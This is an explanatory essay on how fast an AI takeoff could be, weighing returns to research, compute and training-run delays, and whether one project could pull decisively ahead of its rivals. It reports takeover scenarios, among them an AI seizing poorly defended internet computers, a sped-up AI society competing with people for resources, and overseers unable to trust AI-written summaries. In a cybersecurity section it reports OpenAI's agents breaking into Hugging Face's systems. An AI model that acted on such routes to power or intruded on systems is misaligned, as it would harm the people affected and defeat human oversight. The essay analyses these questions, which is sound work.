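Even with unlimited chips, research could slow down as the easy discoveries run out. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares this to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, but later each catch takes hours, days or weeks. He notes that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

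He also warns against projecting fast growth indefinitely. In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and becomes infinite at eighteen months. A well-known 1960 model of the same mathematical kind projected an infinite human population by 2026. It fitted the past well, but population growth slowed, and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion.

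Thorstad is right that nobody should assume growth of this kind without strong evidence. But even though ideas get harder to find, an explosion is possible if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty does. Researchers who study software explosions measure this with r, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. If software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When r is above 1, each doubling of research therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates; when r is below 1, progress slows down.

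Thorstad's own example of chips shows why the distinction matters. Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chip power doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of power, so r was about 5. If chips had done the research in proportion to their power, progress would have accelerated. It didn't, because people did the research, and their number grew much more slowly than chip power.

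#### Returns to software research

For AI software, the estimates of r are much closer to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4, an estimate of 0.83 from a study of chess programs, and one of 1.89 from a study of language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the recent growth rate of software efficiency, which doubles about every nine months, by the growth rate of research staff at the leading laboratories.

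These figures also determine how long progress takes. Suppose research grows in proportion to the efficiency of the software. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows how long software takes to become about a thousand times more efficient (ten doublings) if the first doubling takes nine months. The last column assumes automation makes research ten times faster at the start.

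| r | Thousandfold gain from today's pace | Thousandfold gain from a tenfold faster start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Tadepalli, low end) | 2,700 years | 270 years |
| 0.83 (chess programs) | 15 years | 18 months |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 6 years | 7 months |
| 1.89 (language models) | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| 4 (Eth and Davidson, high end) | 1.8 years | 2 months |

Economists usually ask whether r is above or below 1, since that determines whether progress accelerates forever. But the initial speed of progress can matter more for how long a takeoff lasts. An r of 1.07 technically produces an explosion, but starting from today's pace, the first thousandfold gain in efficiency takes six years. If the pace first jumps tenfold, the same gain takes a year and a half even with an r of 0.83, which produces no explosion. Only values well below 1 reliably prevent a rapid rise. Nobody knows how large a gain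 in efficiency superintelligence requires.

Limited computing power can undo these results even where it sets no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) considers an elasticity of exactly 1 with about two-thirds of the weight on computing. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research output by only 26%, and the effective returns fall to about a third, below the break-even point.

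Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers is about 700 times the staff of the leading developers. If research grew in proportion to labour and r were 1.89, that workforce would make software a thousand times more efficient in under two days. If computing had two-thirds of the weight, 700 times the labour would make research only nine times faster, and the same gain would take about 20 months. Much of this delay would disappear if more efficient software also multiplied the number of useful experiments. The disagreement between forecasts of months and forecasts of years therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

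#### Why AI needs to become both abler and cheaper

Standard models treat AI labour as a quantity, so enough mediocre researchers always equal a brilliant one. Tadepalli considers this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, its research output per unit of computing on those tasks. Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research. Greater capability without greater efficiency would mean spreading the same chips over more and more tasks.

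He estimates AI capability from the length of the software tasks it can complete, which METR measures by how long a skilled person needs to do them. On his assumptions about how research hours divide between long and short tasks, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He calculates a return of 3.45 on capability, far above the break-even value of 1, and only 1.07 on efficiency, which makes efficiency the likelier bottleneck.

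To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times at random from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not a probability of an explosion. The figure depends heavily on the growth of software efficiency, which is poorly known. An explosion occurred in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of that range and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training runs need, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion in many of the draws where the model produces one.

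AI might also accelerate only some kinds of research. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model requires two processes that share the computing. If each uses half and AI reduces one to almost nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Similarly, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Such gains would speed up progress only briefly unless AI also improved the parts that had become the bottleneck.

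AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that systems will become much better at optimising algorithms, coding and mathematics, but not at judging which big research questions to pursue. Such narrow progress could speed up further progress of the same kind for a while without producing superintelligence, which has to be broad. But they don't rule out that a narrow system would find something that also helps in other areas, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

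### Whether AI research was accelerating in 2026

The models leave open what is happening now. Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough answer with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year
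- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index, which nobody has measured
- the number of points that models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they estimate at 6.5

The condition holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that a later Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have taken a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the effect of each extra point seems to be growing.

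This verdict depends on figures that could easily be wrong. They assume threefold algorithmic progress a year, but their survey of the evidence includes a tenfold estimate. With that estimate, the return to research would be about 2, the threshold would fall to 7%, and Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Even a twofold gain is only 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. Labour is also only part of research, so even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the effect on progress.

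Other signs show that AI research uses far more AI than it did, but this doesn't necessarily mean the research is going faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April an Anthropic model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

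An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that staff got access to GPT-6 Astra that summer. Companies don't usually spend that much on a tool they think is useless, but the chart doesn't measure research output.

One test measures results using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. So far, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated from interviews that a further 1% gain takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. The Decoder's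 *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that AI agents had made only small contributions by then.

The speedrun suits AI well because its results are quick and easy to check, so AI's weak performance is notable. But volunteers had already found the easiest improvements, and METR published the test in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out. The field changes within months, so the result may already be out of date.

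### Delays of months and delays of years

A training run is the shortest of the unavoidable delays. If each new generation of AI needs a run of 100 days and superintelligence is five generations away, the runs will take 16 months, however fast the researchers think. This would rule out a takeoff of days or weeks, but not one of a year or two. Better algorithms could shorten the runs. Making training ten times as efficient would cut a 100-day run to ten days, unless the developer used the gain to train a bigger model. Improvements to the software around a model, such as the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, need no new run.

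The need for computing power to run experiments could delay a takeoff by months or by many years, and the evidence doesn't yet show which. A large AI workforce could get through decades of research in months if researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments. If they can learn only from experiments at the scale of the largest models, the same workforce would add little until there were more chips. The delay from ideas getting harder to find is also uncertain. Returns to research effort near or above 1 would allow a takeoff of months, as long as automation produces a large initial jump, while returns of one half would stretch it over decades.

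Building new factories and power plants would delay a takeoff by years, because builders have to repeat much of the work for every large increase in capacity. Computing power now grows 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes almost six years. If superintelligence needs a thousand times today's computing power, even AIs that think instantly would take years to reach it, unless they also find much faster ways to build.

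## Takeoff speed by the calendar, by the machine and against rivals

A takeoff that took five centuries of machine time would be slow in machine time, but at a thousand times human speed it would last only six months by the calendar. It might still leave the first project barely ahead of the next one. Faster hardware shortens the calendar time without reducing the work, and it puts one project ahead of its rivals only if they don't have it too.

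### Slow for the machines, fast for people

Tomasik expects a soft takeoff, but of the arguments for an explosion, he takes the one from clock speed most seriously. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he imagines a human-level AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person and so does a century of thinking in under four days. He allows that this might be a one-time jump, as Hanson argues, but thinks even that could radically change the balance of power between people and machines.

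The hardware argument is a good answer to the objection that ideas get harder to find. If research needs ten times as much work as expected, AIs that are ten times faster still finish it on the original date. But faster thinking doesn't shorten a 100-day training run. AIs a thousand times faster than people could do 274 years' worth of human thinking before the run finished.

Hutter imagines a simulated world in which everything speeds up equally. Its inhabitants notice a change only when they look out at our world, where people seem slower but no less intelligent. People watching from outside soon find the activity too fast to follow. For a while they can record it and study it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. At a thousand times human speed, replaying one day at a pace people could follow would take almost three years.

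The inhabitants could also slow down to talk to people, passing on information only as fast as a human brain can absorb it. Hutter expects even this communication to break down eventually, after which the sped-up society would look to outsiders like a black hole seen from a safe distance. Outsiders would be safe only if the society kept to a fixed amount of matter and turned it into better and better computers. If it expanded by turning more matter into computers, it would compete with people for resources, and Hutter thinks people could probably only flee.

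His two groups of observers are an extreme case, since AI companies' staff and their governments would have fast machines of their own. These people would still think at human speed, but they could have other AIs watch the fast ones and summarise what they did. Faster hardware doesn't solve the problem of whether they could trust the summaries.

### Whether one project pulls ahead

Yudkowsky calls the takeoff he expects "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him describing it as a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson disagrees about the speed and the locality. He extrapolates from earlier changes in economic growth and expects the next one to take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal AIs that don't do what their makers want. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that extrapolating a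 trend is a poor substitute for working out cause and effect.

A takeoff can be fast without being local. Tomasik argues that if much of society already runs on digital minds, their speed gives no single AI project a unique advantage, because any rich and technically skilled group near the frontier could speed up its own research in the same way. He is also convinced by computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a world power by itself would have to outpace the entire world economy, and would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people usually do.

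Bostrom replies, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that a project doesn't have to outperform the whole world, because most of the world's research capability isn't directed at the project's system. Suppose everyone else does a hundred times as much thinking as the project, but only half a percent of it helps to improve that kind of system. The project then contributes twice as much useful effort as everyone else combined.

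Tomasik answers that this depends on how much progress a given number of people can make. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, took 15 people about four years, but they used tools that millions of others had developed. Taking over the world would require a far larger advance. However, a single AI that did engineering a thousand times faster than a person could do Watson's 60 person-years of work in about three weeks. But a rival's AI could do the same, and Bostrom's argument is much weaker when rivals concentrate on the same kind of system, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

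#### Engelbart's tools

Hanson's main example against a local takeoff is Douglas Engelbart's team, which tried something similar. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the two men's blog posts from 2008, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool. Its tools help improve one another, and it keeps the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Engelbart, an engineer, came closest to carrying out such a plan. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone.

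Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He says the best competitor's lead grows when early wins make later ones easier, and shrinks when information leaks and competitors share standards. He thinks information leaks are the main reason farming and industry produced less dominant winners than the origin of life, when one form of life apparently eliminated all the others.

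Yudkowsky accepts the whole list but adds "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output can be used in its further work. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replies that he doesn't see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI, because his tools could improve only as fast as people used them. Hanson's point about small insights is stronger, but a project with millions of AI copies could find many of them without an outside community, though it would still have to keep them secret. Chips are easier to keep from rivals than ideas, because only one company can use a given chip at a time, while any number can use the same algorithm. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends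 them against other AIs.

### A four-month lead

Suppose one project's AIs start doing research at 30 times human speed, and its closest rival reaches the same point four months later. In those four months, the leader does ten years of research, measured in machine time. If the rival then follows the same path at the same speed, it reaches every later milestone four calendar months after the leader. The table applies this to the earlier examples, in which getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 50 years of research.

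| Speed of research | Leader's takeoff | Machine time in a four-month lead | Rival's progress when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 10 years | 20 months | 97% |
| 30 times human | 20 months | 10 years | 80% |
| 150 times human | 4 months | 50 years | About to start |
| 1,000 times human | 18 days | 333 years | More than three months from starting |

The lead is four months in every row, but it matters much more in a short takeoff. At five times human speed, the rival has almost finished its own takeoff when the leader finishes. Above 150 times human speed, the leader has a superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. Faster thinking can therefore make the same four-month lead decisive.

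Unequal hardware also lengthens the lead. If the leader does research at 30 times human speed and the rival, with fewer chips, at only 15 times, the same 50 years of work takes the leader 20 months and the rival 40. Because the rival also started four months late, it finishes two years after the leader.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, uses similar reasoning to argue that even gradual growth could let one project dominate the world. He disputes the view, which he had often heard, that many projects would grow together while trading and stealing technology, and that coalitions would hold back whoever was ahead. He argues that a lead of 0.3 to three years could be enough if technology advances 10 to 100 times faster than usual. Three years at ten times the usual pace, or 0.3 years at a hundred times, equals 30 years of ordinary progress. By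 this standard, a four-month lead would be decisive only at about 90 times the usual pace.

His argument fails if leaks also become ten or more times faster. Suppose rivals now take four months to learn what the leader knows. If AI does that work 30 times faster too, it takes four days, and the leader's advantage in machine time is still four months. The dispute is partly about what causes the delay. Analysing a competitor's model or rewriting its code is mostly thinking, which fast machines can speed up, whereas getting more chips or hiring away a rival's staff takes calendar time.

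A large lead also doesn't determine how its holder will use it. Tomasik notes that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. But he thinks AI would allow much better surveillance and control, so an AI monopoly might last longer without drastic use of force.

### How far behind followers are in 2026

The four months in the example match Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while companies keep closed models on their own servers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test is lenient, because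 an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the data. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average to six months.

The estimate measures how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level, not how long the followers will take to catch up. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The estimate also leaves out unreleased models and any difference in the computing power available for the next step.

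It also doesn't measure how far the leading project is ahead of its closest rival. On 5 February, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3 and 155.9 on the index, and two weeks later Google released one that scored 156.6. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the scores don't show that any of the three was clearly ahead. At 30 times human speed, even a two-week lead would amount to 14 months of machine time, but it would matter only if the project kept the lead secret.

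Other estimates of the open models' lag vary with the date and the test:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open model was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.
- Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1. It cautions that such comparisons use simple test set-ups instead of the harnesses that companies train their models to work in.
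- *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though the outside services that run open models for private tests may make them look worse than they are.

Much of this lag depends on what leaders let others use. Followers can train their models on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Many people believe Chinese companies have relied on it, though several of them deny this. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter limits on distillation and on renting advanced chips could widen the Chinese lag from 3–6 months to about nine. Machines running at 30 times human speed would fit more than 22 years of work at human speed into nine months. All these lags come from a period when people still did much of the research,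 so they may not last into a takeoff.

### Fast machines as a defence

Tomasik thinks a human-level AI will arrive in a world where weaker AIs are already better than people at many narrower tasks, not in today's world. Some of those weaker AIs will be able to respond at machine speed on people's behalf. For example, a military planning program trained on war games could suggest responses to a hostile AI. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading sent the stock market into a downward spiral faster than people could understand what was happening, and an automatic circuit breaker stopped the fall.

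The circuit breaker worked because the exchange controlled the market and had decided in advance when to halt it. A government can't halt a rival's computers that way. But people did use a simple, fast machine to limit the damage from other fast machines, without having to keep up with them.

Computer security is a harder test because attackers adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

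One of the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports the critic. In it, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, who were still vulnerable because delivering the fixes took longer than turning them into attacks.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to prepare. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten. The institute warns that a shorter lag leaves less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If defenders had the best closed models and these worked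 at 30 times human speed, a four-month lag would give them ten years of machine time to find weaknesses and write fixes, but hospitals would still have only four months to install the fixes.
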